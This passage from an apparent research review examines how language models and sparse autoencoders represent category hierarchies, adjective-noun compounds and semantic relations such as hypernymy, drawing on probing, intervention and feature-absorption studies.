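Similarity is usually the same in both directions, but the category relation isn't. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore reversed the questions, asking whether birds are daxable given that robins are. The models changed from "yes" to "no" in only 24 to 49% of cases. Answering "yes" to the reversed question isn't necessarily a mistake, because robins having a property is some evidence that birds in general have it.

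The subspace was more sensitive to direction in some models than in others. The researchers repeated swaps that had changed "no" to "yes", this time with the nouns in both questions reversed. Swaps at the end of the second noun still produced "yes" in 7 to 8% of cases for Gemma 2 9B and 6 to 16% for Llama 3 8B, but in 71 to 77% for Gemma 2 2B.

Gemma 2 9B still favoured "yes" in about half of the reversed questions, so it probably reaches those answers partly through other directions or at other tokens. This is evidence that its subspace carries more than a symmetrical measure of similarity. Gemma 2 2B's result depends on the prompt, since a different wording lowered its figures to between 22% and 27%.

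### Evidence from other models

If a model derives properties from categories, changing something's category should change the properties the model assigns to it. *TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tested this in Llama 2 7B with 976 changes, such as turning a cobra into a dog. When a prompt told the model to imagine the new category, it named that category every time but chose the right new properties in only 47% of cases. An editing method that rewrites the model's weights reached 43% on properties, and people reached 86%. The model's existing associations with cobras may have competed with the new category, as the similarity account would predict.

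Newer models show a related confusion between whether an argument is valid and whether its conclusion is plausible. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave ten models from the Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families arguments about nested categories such as labradors, dogs and canines. Qwen 2.5 32B recognised every valid argument with a true conclusion but only 61% of valid arguments with a false one. In the two main models, the directions for "valid" and "true" had cosine similarities of 0.53 to 0.64, and adding one direction could change judgements about the other property.

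Reasoning step by step nearly removed the effect in Qwen 3 14B. Rodriguez and colleagues required their models to answer immediately, which may have made similarity more influential than it would be if the models could reason first. Bertolazzi and colleagues also built vectors that reduced the confusion between validity and truth, so two directions can overlap and still be partly separable. However, they studied truth rather than similarity, and they didn't repeat the search for an inheritance subspace.

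The wording of the premise also affects whether graded inheritance is an error. "Dogs are daxable" allows exceptions, so a model can reasonably be less confident that an unusual dog is daxable. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* (Padmanabhan, Song and Misra, 2026) found that Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B extended a new property to a particular bear most readily after "all bears", less readily after "bears" and least after "some bears". Children and adults show the same order. Repeating the similarity experiment with "all dogs are daxable" would be a stricter test, because similarity should then make no difference.

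### Entanglement and separate relations

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are "fundamentally entangled" in the models. Their results show that the subspace they found contains both, but their search did not favor subspaces that separate the two, so a model could still have a cleaner one.

Suppose a model encodes membership and similarity along perpendicular directions and uses both to answer. It is right 95% of the time when they agree and 65% when they conflict. In the odd-one-out test data, they agree in about 66% of pairs. A swap can move both kinds of information from the source, or move only membership and leave the base's similarity in place. The expected scores are:

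| Information swapped | Mixed pairs | Conflicting pairs with opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Membership and similarity | 85% | 65% |
| Membership only | 80% | 95% |

On mixed pairs, moving both membership and similarity does better because the source's similarity usually agrees with its membership, while the base's similarity agrees with the source's membership only half the time. A search trained on such pairs would therefore select the mixed subspace even though the model has a clean one. On conflicting pairs with opposite answers, moving only membership does better. If the source is a hose and the base is a spear, moving only membership combines the hose's membership with the spear's greater similarity, and both favour "yes". Training the search on these pairs would be better for finding a clean membership subspace.

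Even if the search found a subspace that can't be divided in this way, it couldn't show whether the category and property relations share a subspace, use the same map or can change independently. That's because the search varied the nouns and kept the property fixed, so it couldn't find a part of the activation that represents "has the property".

The same method could address this by varying both the category link and the property link. One search would look for the coordinates that encode whether corgis are dogs, and another for those that encode whether dogs have the property. If swapping each set changed only the corresponding link, the model would represent the two links separately when it makes the inference.

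## Adjectives and compounds: when a property makes a subcategory

"Dogs are daxable" gives a property to a whole category, whereas "red car" uses a property to pick out a subcategory. Red cars are a subcategory of cars, just as sedans are, so modified nouns are the hard case for any claim that a model distinguishes category relations from property relations.

Dropping the property from "red car" gives "car", and broadening the category gives "red vehicle". Both fall under "vehicle", but neither contains the other, because some cars aren't red and some red vehicles aren't cars. "Red car" therefore has two parents, so the hierarchy is a lattice, like those in Formal Concept Analysis, rather than a tree.

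### How adjectives act on a category

The route through "red vehicle" exists only for some adjectives. Linguists call "red" intersective, because the red cars are the intersection of the red things and the cars. Since all cars are vehicles, anything in that intersection is also a red vehicle:

cars ⊆ vehicles, so (red things ∩ cars) ⊆ (red things ∩ vehicles).

"Skilful" is subsective. Skilful surgeons are a subset of surgeons, but they are not the intersection of surgeons with a general set of skilful things. A skilful surgeon who plays the piano may be a terrible pianist. "Small" is also subsective, because a small elephant is still a large animal.

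"Fake" is privative, meaning that no fake gun is a gun. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) points out that a theory of meaning can't simply intersect such an adjective with its noun. Adjectives like "alleged" are less definite, since an alleged criminal may or may not be a criminal.

Bertolini, Weeds and Weir (2022), in *Testing Large Language Models on Compositionality and Inference with Phrase-Level Adjective-Noun Entailment*, distinguish the classes by three inferences:

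| Phrase | Class | Is it in the noun's category? | Is it in the broader category? | Does the adjective carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | Intersective | yes (car) | yes (vehicle) | yes (red vehicle) |
| Small elephant | Subsective | yes (elephant) | yes (animal) | no (small animal) |
| Fake gun | Privative | no (gun) | no (weapon) | yes (fake weapon) |

An adjective can change class with its noun. "Big" is intersective in "big truck" but not in "big fool".

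Even an intersective adjective doesn't always create a subcategory. Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021), in *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, contrast "red car" with "red strawberry", which refers to more or less the same things as "strawberry". A property narrows a category only if some members lack it, so to identify subcategories, a model has to represent how common the property is among the category's members.

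To test whether BERT distinguishes describing a category from narrowing it, researchers hid the first word of sentences like "all bananas are healthy". The larger version of BERT gave "all" a score of 0.220 for properties that people had judged true of all or most members of a category, and 0.221 for properties judged true of fewer members. A score of 1 would mean that "all" was always its top choice. BERT's predictions therefore gave no sign of the distinction. But after training on pairs of sentences that differed by one adjective, BERT was better than earlier systems at judging whether the adjective changed the meaning.

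A modifier can also remove a property that the noun normally implies. *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,613 such cases, including rotten apples, which aren't crisp. A peeled apple is an exception to "apples are red", just as a penguin is to "birds fly". Subcategories made by a modifier thus follow the same pattern of defaults and exceptions as named ones. The paper tested only what models wrote, so its results don't show whether their activations also follow this pattern.

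### From "big cat" to "animal"

If "big cat" is related to "cat" in the same way as "dog" is to "animal", a classifier that has learned one relation should recognise the other. Baroni, Bernardi and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Entailment above the word level in distributional semantics*, using vectors based on word counts. They counted how often nouns, verbs and adjectives appeared in the same sentence as each word or phrase in about 2.8 billion words of text, and adjusted the counts for chance. They gave "big cat" its own vector, as if it were a single word.

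They trained a classifier on 1,246 true pairs, such as "big cat, cat", and 1,244 false ones made by shuffling the nouns, such as "big cat, dog". They then tested it on 2,770 pairs of single nouns from WordNet, half of them true. About a third of the false test pairs were true pairs in reverse order, such as "leader, pope", and the rest were made by shuffling.

| Method | Accuracy on noun pairs |
|---|---|
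| Classifier trained on noun pairs | 88.6% |
| Inclusion measure, adjusted on adjective-noun pairs | 70.4% |
| Classifier trained on adjective-noun pairs | 69.3% |
| Cosine similarity of the two words | 57.6% |
| Guess that the rarer word is the narrower one | 53.3% |

The inclusion measure checks whether the contexts typical of the first term are also typical of the second. Every sentence that contains "big cat" contains "cat", so the phrase's contexts are always among the noun's. The measure accepts a pair that scores above a cut-off, and the best cut-off was 0.26 for adjective-noun pairs and 0.24 for noun pairs.

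Baroni and colleagues conclude that both kinds of pair involve the same relation, in which the broader term occurs in the narrower term's contexts and in others. On this reading, the vectors reflect how general a term is in the same way whether a property or a name marks off the subcategory.

Frequency could produce a similar signal, because a phrase is always rarer than its noun and a common word occurs in more contexts. But frequency can't fully explain the classifier's success. The false training pairs also put a phrase before a noun, so preferring pairs with the rarer term first would hardly have helped in training. And the frequency rule did little better than guessing on the noun pairs.

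Lexical memorisation is also unlikely to explain the transfer. Shuffling leaves each noun about equally common in true and false pairs, so the classifier couldn't learn that certain nouns are usually categories. However, memorisation may have raised the 88.6% for the classifier trained on noun pairs, since the same words could appear in both the training and test pairs.

A more serious alternative is that the classifier learned to detect related meanings. To separate "big cat, cat" from "big cat, dog", it only had to detect that a big cat resembles a cat, and no training pair was in reverse order. On the noun pairs, a classifier that accepted all related words in either order and rejected all others would be right about 83% of the time. Plain cosine similarity did much worse, so the classifier must have used something better, but that could still be a better measure of relatedness. Separate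 scores for the reversed pairs would help settle this, but Baroni and colleagues don't give them.

The classifier at least learned something specific to nouns. On pairs like "all dogs, some dogs", where the first phrase also implies the second, it scored 52.4%, about the same as rejecting every pair would.

Kober, Bertolini and colleagues (2020), in *Data Augmentation for Hypernymy Detection*, used the same idea to get more training data. They added pairs like "small dog, dog" to sets of ordinary category pairs, along with false pairs like "fast car, red car". Their classifiers became better at recognising category pairs, and in almost all cases the artificial pairs helped more than extra real ones. This supports the idea that the two kinds of pair have something in common. But adding artificial vectors that stood for no word also helped, so part of the gain may have come from having more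 examples.

Kober and colleagues used static word embeddings. No one appears to have published a repetition of the 2012 experiment on transformer activations. A repetition would need a different design, because "red car" and "car" end in the same token and a classifier could accept the pair for that reason alone. Pairs like "red automobile, car" would avoid this, and reversed pairs in the training set would force the classifier to learn which term is broader.

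### What models answer and what their activations encode

Bertolini and colleagues turned their three inferences into a test called PLANE, with 312 adjectives, about 7,800 nouns and 1.9 million questions. They labelled the questions by rule, and one rule is that "small Y" never follows from "small X". This applies even to "small mouse" and "small animal", because a model would need extra knowledge about mice to draw the conclusion.

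The researchers first gave BERT and five related models two solved examples with each question. Average F1 scores were 70 to 99 for intersective adjectives but only 20 to 48 for subsective ones. The models tended to repeat the answer from the examples, which is always right for intersective adjectives because all three inferences hold. When they instead trained BERT on PLANE, it reached 85% accuracy on adjectives and nouns that weren't in its training questions. The researchers suspect that BERT partly relied on word fragments, since the adjective classes differ in how often BERT splits their words into pieces.

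Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, compared the answers and activations of 12 models with 2 to 14 billion parameters from the LLaMA-2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families. The models' answers to the PLANE questions had F1 scores from 33.3 to 42.7. Five models scored 33.33, the score a model would get by giving the same answer to every question in a balanced test.

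Dhar and colleagues then trained linear classifiers on the activations from every fifth layer to predict the right answer. These probes did better than chance across models and layers, and usually did best in the middle layers. Model size and instruction tuning made little difference to their accuracy. The researchers conclude that models encode how adjectives and nouns combine but often fail to use this information when they answer.

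The gap is real, but the comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled questions, whereas the models had to guess how the test treats cases like the small mouse. Dhar and colleagues also don't rule out that the same adjectives appeared in a probe's training and test questions, in which case it could have memorised each adjective's class. They acknowledge that, without interventions, they can't say whether the models use what the probes detect.

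Another limitation of PLANE is that the broader term in every question is a true hypernym of the noun, so a model never has to decide whether a car is a vehicle. It can answer using only the class of the adjective and the form of the question. A successful probe is therefore evidence that the activations distinguish classes of adjective, but not that they encode "red car" as a subcategory.

Dhar and colleagues also wrote 45 questions that come closer to this. Each has a noun, a true subcategory and a compound that only looks like one, such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat". Asked which was closer in meaning to the noun, the models picked the true subcategory 45% to 96% of the time. It was usually closer in the models' activations as well. But a trenchcoat resembles a coat, so similarity alone could explain both results.

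### Whether the adjective changes with its noun

If "French" makes the same contribution to every noun and "skilled" doesn't, the activation at "skilled" should vary more from noun to noun than the activation at "French". Goodale and Mascarenhas tested this in *Systematic polysemy in adjective-noun combination in contextual word embeddings*. They used four models that read in both directions and changed only the profession in sentences such as "Robert is a skilled surgeon".

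In all four models, the activations of intersective adjectives varied least when the profession changed. Adjectives like "tall", which take a standard of comparison from the noun, varied a little more. Adjectives like "good" varied more still, since a good plumber and a good musician are good at different things. The group containing "fake", "alleged" and "former" varied most. The differences between the groups disappeared when the researchers changed the person's name instead of the profession.

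They then trained one linear probe to predict the adjective's final activation from its starting vector, and another to predict it from the starting vectors of both adjective and noun. The table shows how much the noun improved the prediction, measured by cosine similarity.

| Model | "French" | "Tall" | "Good" | "Alleged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilRoBERTa, trained to compare sentences | 0.045 | 0.060 | 0.093 | 0.113 |
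| BERT base | 0.004 | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| BERT large | −0.002 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| RoBERTa large | −0.004 | −0.005 | −0.004 | −0.007 |

The predicted order is clear in the first model and faint in the two versions of BERT. When the researchers replaced real professions with invented noun vectors, only the first model still showed a benefit from the noun, and only for adjectives like "good" and "alleged". Nouns didn't vary more with adjectives like "fake" than with other adjectives. This was unexpected because some theories hold that "fake" stretches the meaning of "gun" to cover things that aren't guns.

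These results can't carry over directly to models that read from left to right. Such models process the adjective before the noun, so any adjustment has to happen at the noun or later.

In *Montague semantics and modifier consistency measurement in neural language models*, Carvalho, Manino and colleagues (2022) looked at vectors for whole phrases and found little difference between the classes of adjective. They reasoned that if "Canadian writer" is an intersection, its vector should be closer to the vectors for "Canadian" and "writer" than those two are to each other. Phrases passed this test at least 95% of the time in every model, including phrases with privative adjectives. However, the average of two vectors always lies between them, so a model that only averaged the word vectors would pass with any adjective.

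Another of their tests measures whether "Canadian writer" is closer to "Canadian surgeon" than "skilful writer" is to "skilful surgeon". Four of the six transformers favoured the intersective pair, in 66 to 76% of comparisons, while the other two favoured the subsective pair. Averages of word2vec vectors also favoured the intersective pair, in 75% of comparisons, even though averaging adds the same "skilful" vector to both nouns. The score may therefore reflect how strongly each adjective's vector affects the average rather than whether its meaning adapts to the noun, so the apparent partial support for Goodale and Mascarenhas is uncertain.

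### Relations inside compounds

Nouns can also narrow other nouns. A gas lamp, a battery lamp and a cabin lamp are all kinds of lamp, but the first uses gas, the second uses a battery and the third is located in a cabin. The compound makes the category explicit, but the reader has to infer how the modifier relates to the lamp.

In *Investigating noun-noun compound relation representations in autoregressive large language models*, Kendrick, Ormerod and colleagues (2025) tested whether this unstated relation can be read from activations. They used 300 compounds in groups of five. Each group had a target, such as "gas lamp", and four other compounds that each shared one word with it, two with the same relation and two with a different one. If the model encodes the relation, its representation of "gas lamp" should be closer to that of "battery lamp" than to that of "cabin lamp".

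The correlation between similarity and having the same relation was weak. It peaked at 0.21 in a middle layer of Llama 3.2 3B, at the word after the compound. GPT-2, Phi-1 and a small DeepSeek model reached 0.16 to 0.18. The control, a BERT model trained on Japanese, did poorly.

Kendrick and colleagues also used language models to predict people's judgements of which of 18 relations suited each of 60 compounds. Predictions from GPT-2 and DeepSeek were better when the model had read the two nouns together, while those from Phi-1 and Llama were about as good when it had read them in separate sentences. Gas, for example, is usually something that a device uses, so a probe can often guess the relation from the individual words even if the model has not combined them. This resembles the shortcut in which a classifier recognises typical category words.

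### Red cars and sedans

No study has directly compared subcategories made by a property with named ones inside a transformer. The closest evidence for a shared code is the transfer from "big cat" to "dog", which comes from word counts and may reflect relatedness. Studies of transformers show that activations carry some information about an adjective's class and, more weakly, about the relation inside a compound. Neither result shows whether transformers represent the relation between "red car" and "car" in the same way as the one between "sedan" and "car".

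If "sedan" is a single token, it has its own unembedding, so Park and colleagues' method can include it in the category "car". The phrase "red car" has no unembedding, so the model has to build its representation from the two words as it processes the text. It is an open question whether that representation resembles the representation of a named subcategory.

The two routes to "vehicle" suggest a way to test whether the model also separates the property from the category. If it does, dropping "red" should be the same step on both routes:

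v(red car) − v(car) ≈ v(red vehicle) − v(vehicle),

where v is the activation after the model has read the phrase. A model that merely added up word vectors would pass this test as well, but it would also pass with "small elephant" and "small animal". A model that adapts "small" to the noun should fail with "small" and pass with "red".

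## Sparse autoencoders and the merging of general and specific features

In most of the methods described so far, a researcher picks concepts such as "red" or "vehicle" and looks for them in a model's vectors. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require choosing concepts in advance. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Researchers hoped that these vectors would be the model's own concepts. If so, they could check whether the set has separate vectors for "animal" and "furry".

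### Training without labels

The network has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of strengths f, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

f = σ(W_enc·h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec·f + b_dec.

The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and each column of W_dec is the vector that the feature contributes. Together the columns form a dictionary, which often has tens of thousands of features for activations with a few thousand dimensions. Training minimises

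‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·Σ f_i.

The first part is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second, weighted by λ, is a penalty on the total strength of the features, which pushes most strengths to zero. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on how many features can be active at once. Training uses no labels, and researchers name a feature afterwards by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

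The hope rested on the assumptions that a model represents each concept as a direction and that only a few of its many concepts are present at any one token. If both hold, the sum with the fewest parts should be made of the model's own directions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) showed this in a simple case, where they built artificial activations from four perpendicular directions that occurred independently, and the autoencoder recovered all four.

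### Why one feature is cheaper than two

They then changed the data so that one direction occurred only with another, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". The autoencoder still had a feature for the broad direction, but this feature was no longer active when the narrow direction was present. The narrow feature's vector had become the sum of both directions.

The cause is the penalty. Suppose a model represents "animal" by a vector a and whatever distinguishes dogs by a vector d, both of length 1 and perpendicular. Its activation for a dog is a + d, and the autoencoder can rebuild it perfectly in two ways:

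| Coding of a dog | Active features | Penalty (for λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "dog" separately | 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| One merged feature, (a + d)/√2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

The table assumes that every feature's vector has length 1. Designers usually impose this constraint because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by making the vectors longer and the strengths smaller. The proof in *A is for Absorption* omits the constraint, so the penalty there falls from 2 to 1. The merged feature also has an advantage in designs that limit the number of active features, because it lets another feature be active.

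The dictionary still needs an "animal" feature for other animals, and that feature has to switch off for dogs. The encoder can do this by taking an activation's inner product with a − d, which is 1 for a cat and 1 − 1 = 0 for a dog. The resulting feature looks like "animal" but is active only for animals other than dogs. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption.

A larger dictionary has room for merged features for cats, robins and other common animals too. Eventually the broad feature may disappear, so that the vector a remains only as a component of the narrow ones. This is called feature splitting, and it can be harmless. For example, a dictionary for Google's Gemma 2 2B has one feature for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with a capital "L", and anyone who finds both can combine them. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature seems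 intact.

Neither effect requires a strict hierarchy. In another of the artificial tests, the narrow direction occurred without the broad one 5% of the time. The broad feature in that test had a strength of 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1 when it occurred alone. A property that most members of a category share, such as flying in birds, could therefore be partly absorbed as well. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with independent concepts. Representing a red triangle with a single "red triangle" feature uses one fewer active feature than representing it with separate "red" and "triangle" features, even though neither concept implies the other.

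### The missing S in "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model, Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for that model. They tested whether the autoencoders' features could identify the first letter of a token. Because the right answer is known for every token, they could train a linear probe for each letter and compare it with the features.

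One feature seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on the token "short". A feature for variants of "short" was active instead. The "short" feature's vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first feature's. But the "short" feature was about five times as active as the first feature usually was, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

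Setting the "short" feature to zero changed the model's score for the correct letter much more than removing any other feature did. When the researchers removed the S direction from the feature's vector before zeroing it, the effect nearly vanished. The model was therefore using the S direction at "short" even though the dictionary's S feature did not activate there. This is stronger evidence than a gap in the list of texts that activate the S feature.

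Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and some for Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in autoencoders with larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. They probably undercounted it, because they included only cases where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

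Absorption can happen whenever one concept reliably comes with another, not only in taxonomies, since starting with S is a property of the word "short" rather than a category of things. There is less evidence of absorption among categories of things. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found that a dictionary of 300 features had one for female words. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own feature.

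### Merging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but mixes correlated concepts together. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that this happens when an autoencoder has fewer features than the model has concepts. The reconstruction error term causes the mixing, rather than the sparsity penalty. When there is no room for a separate "flies" feature, a "bird" feature that includes some of "flies" reconstructs most birds better. The mixing gets worse as the dictionary shrinks, so no choice of size avoids both problems.

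The broad feature can also replace the narrow ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it is the reverse of what happened to "short". They consider an activation with k related concepts present, such as several fruits, whose vectors share a common part and each have a distinct part of length α. If every active feature costs λ, coding the fruits separately costs λk and leaves no error. A single "fruit" feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The single feature is cheaper when

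λ > α²k / (k − 1).

For α = 1, this threshold is 2 with two fruits and 1.11 with ten. With only one fruit, the broad feature alone never gives a lower loss, because it also uses one active feature and leaves an error.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on WordNet categories in dictionaries for Pythia 160M. They measured how much better a dictionary matched a category's direction than its members' directions. For categories they had not used to develop the measure, this difference correlated negatively with the estimated threshold, as predicted (−0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11). Randomly grouped members didn't reproduce these correlations. However, adding a member's direction to the activation raised the score of the category name as much as adding the category's own direction did, so the intervention didn't separate the broad concept from the narrow ones.

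### Three designs for keeping the hierarchy

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, reconstructs each activation several times, first with a small group of features, then with larger groups that contain the smaller ones. In their main test, the groups had 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 features, and training minimised the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

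Suppose "animal" is in the first group and "dog" is in a later one. When the first group has to rebuild a + d by itself, its squared error is 2 if "animal" is inactive and 1 if it is active. Switching "animal" off for dogs therefore adds a penalty that an ordinary autoencoder doesn't impose. This protects against merging only between groups, since two features in the same group are subject to the same errors and can still merge.

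On the first-letter test in Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka autoencoder had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary design. It also needed only one feature per letter instead of three. But it explained 70% of the variation in the activations instead of 72%, and training took about 50% longer. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), Google's later Gemma Scope 2 autoencoders for Gemma 3 use a Matryoshka loss.

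Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy of broad and narrow features into the network. Each broad feature has its own small autoencoder, which runs only when the broad feature is active and can add at most one narrow feature. Following the theory of Park and colleagues, the design treats "corgi" as "dog" plus a refinement. The "corgi" feature can be active only when "dog" is, so it can't replace "dog".

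The autoencoder was trained on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed activations better than an ordinary autoencoder of the same top-level size. It also showed less absorption on the first-letter test, and its absorption grew more slowly with dictionary size. Its features were more consistent across languages. When the eight strongest features on the last token of an English sentence were compared with those for its French translation, an average of 8.4 features out of a possible 16 appeared in only one of the two sets, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary design.

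The subfeatures are not always kinds of the broad feature. "Divorce" and "engagement" are subfeatures of "marriage", and Stanford is a subfeature of "Bay Area". The architecture requires only that the narrow feature never occurs without the broad one, and this is also true of places and their parts or topics and their details. Finding such a pair is therefore not evidence of a taxonomic relation.

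The third design changes how the encoder chooses features. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used matching pursuit, an older method that picks features one at a time. It finds the feature whose vector v has the largest inner product with the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on the remainder r:

r_new = r − (v·r)·v.

The remainder is always perpendicular to the feature just chosen. Costa and colleagues expected this to suit hierarchies that have the right angles Park and colleagues had reported.

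A test of matching pursuit used artificial data with 20 concepts, three of which had three subconcepts each. Ordinary sparse autoencoders merged the broad concepts into the features for their subconcepts. The Matryoshka design kept the two levels apart but distorted the similarities among subconcepts of the same concept. Matching pursuit recovered both the separate levels and the similarities, except when the subconcepts were very similar. It also reconstructed the activations of four vision models more accurately than other designs with the same number of active features, but the evidence from language models was only preliminary.

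Choosing features in sequence doesn't by itself prevent merging. If the dictionary contains both "animal" and the merged dog feature, the dog activation a + d has an inner product of 1 with "animal" and 1.41 with the merged feature. Matching pursuit therefore selects the merged feature, which leaves no residual.

### How the designs compare

Later tests favour the Matryoshka design over matching pursuit. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) found that on GPT-2 small the Matryoshka version had much less splitting and absorption than an ordinary autoencoder, while matching pursuit had more of both, although it rebuilt the activations best. Their own design, which assigns each narrow feature to a broad one during training, did about as well as Matryoshka.

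*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known concepts, most of them arranged in trees. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the concepts best, even though they rebuilt the activations poorly. Matching pursuit autoencoders rebuilt the activations well by exploiting small accidental overlaps between directions, without learning the concepts. No design was perfect, even though the data met the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders.

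Some of the evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders has weakened. Bussmann and colleagues also reported large gains on two scores that measure how cleanly deleting features removes a concept. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that both scores can get worse as an autoencoder trains, and advised against using them. The audit didn't cover the absorption score.

The least encouraging results come from images. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six types of autoencoder and found mostly two-level hierarchies. The Matryoshka versions reduced complete absorption, but a broad feature still tended to weaken as a narrow one grew stronger. In the architecture of Muchane and colleagues, the narrow features were almost never more specific than the broad ones above them. Matching pursuit produced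 no hierarchy, or only a single group, because similar features were rarely active together. These results may not carry over to text, where Muchane and colleagues found many sensible examples.

One hierarchy placed angels under "birds", probably because of their wings and feathers, and another put swimming pools and billiards tables under "pool". Cao, Nhat and colleagues found a worse case in text, where a feature for political words such as "Republican" counted as a kind of time expression because the "time" feature happened to be weakly active on the same tokens. The researchers therefore also require the broad feature's vector to point towards the narrow concept. This excludes such accidents but would still accept a link based on a shared property.

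### What a dictionary can say about a model

If a dictionary has no "animal" feature, the model may still have an "animal" direction that the dictionary has divided among its features for dogs, cats and robins. The missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. A better test, which Chanin and colleagues applied to "short", is to train a probe for the missing concept, look for its direction in the narrow features, and check whether removing that direction changes the model's output.

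A merged feature is equally weak evidence that the model itself merges a category with its details. Suppose a model represents a dog as the sum of three perpendicular unit vectors, for "animal", "furry" and what is particular to dogs. Separate features would incur a penalty of 3, while a single feature would incur a penalty of √3, about 1.73. Training would favour the single feature even though the model keeps the category and the property completely separate.

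The merged vector also can't show whether the model or the autoencoder combined "animal" with "dog", because absorption produces the same sum that Park and colleagues' theory predicts for the model's own "dog" vector. The two cases differ in whether the "animal" feature is also active when the text is about a dog. The same problem affects searches for sparse features that encode relations such as hypernymy and hyponymy, since a general "is a kind of" feature could be inactive wherever a narrower one, perhaps for dog breeds, applies.

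## Telling hierarchical relations apart: the direct comparisons

A feature or probe that responds to "robin, bird" might respond just as well to "wing, robin". Researchers can rule this out only by testing several relations on the same model, and most studies of hierarchies have tested only one. Two studies from 2026 compare several relations in Llama 3.1 8B, but their scores differ so much that they appear to contradict each other.

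### Six relations from separate sentences

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao and colleagues used their bilinear probe to classify noun pairs as unrelated or as having one of six relations. "Robin, bird" is a hypernymy pair and "bird, robin" a hyponymy pair. In a holonymy pair, the second word names the whole ("leg, body"), and in a meronymy pair it names a part ("body, leg"). The other two relations are synonymy and antonymy.

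The two words always came from different sentences, and no word appeared in both the training and the test pairs. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show scores minus the score of a probe trained on random vectors.

| Relation | F1 | F1, random score subtracted | Right in both orders, random score subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
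| Holonymy | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Meronymy | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Synonymy | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Antonymy | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Unrelated | 0.62 | 0.46 | not applicable |

The probe was best at recognising unrelated pairs. It did better on the four hierarchical relations than on synonymy and antonymy, but none of the six was easy to identify. Llama still did better on the hierarchical relations than the other systems tested, which were ModernBERT, the diffusion model LLaDA, and static fastText vectors. FastText scored 0.12 for hypernymy and 0.14 for holonymy after the subtraction.

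Holonymy scores slightly higher than hypernymy in the third column but much lower in the second. The order differs because a probe trained on random vectors gets about 0.24 for hypernymy, which is common in the data, and only about 0.05 for holonymy, which is rarer. The holonymy results also come from 353 pairs of word senses, about a tenth as many as for hypernymy. The study is therefore poor evidence that Llama represents either relation more clearly than the other.

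The scores also don't show how well the probe distinguishes hypernymy from holonymy. A low F1 score for hypernymy could mean that the probe often mislabeled categories as wholes, or that it often mislabeled related words as unrelated. Cao and colleagues report a score for each relation but not which relations the probe confused with each other.

### Direction and distance

The last column of the table gives the results of the reversal test, which a pair passes only if the probe is right in both orders. Before the subtraction, 25% of hypernymy pairs and 7% of holonymy pairs passed with Llama's probe. A pair can fail because the probe misses the relation, so these figures understate how often the probe gets the direction right when it detects a hierarchy.

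The form of the probe may also lower them. It has a separate matrix for each relation, and for word vectors x and y the two scores are

hypernymy(x, y) = xᵀ W_hyper y

hyponymy(y, x) = yᵀ W_hypo x = xᵀ W_hypoᵀ y.

The two scores are equal for every pair only if each matrix is the transpose of the other, meaning that the rows of one are the columns of the other. The training doesn't require this, so the probe has to learn it from examples, but the data contain only one order of each pair. Some of the weakness in direction may therefore come from the probe rather than from Llama.

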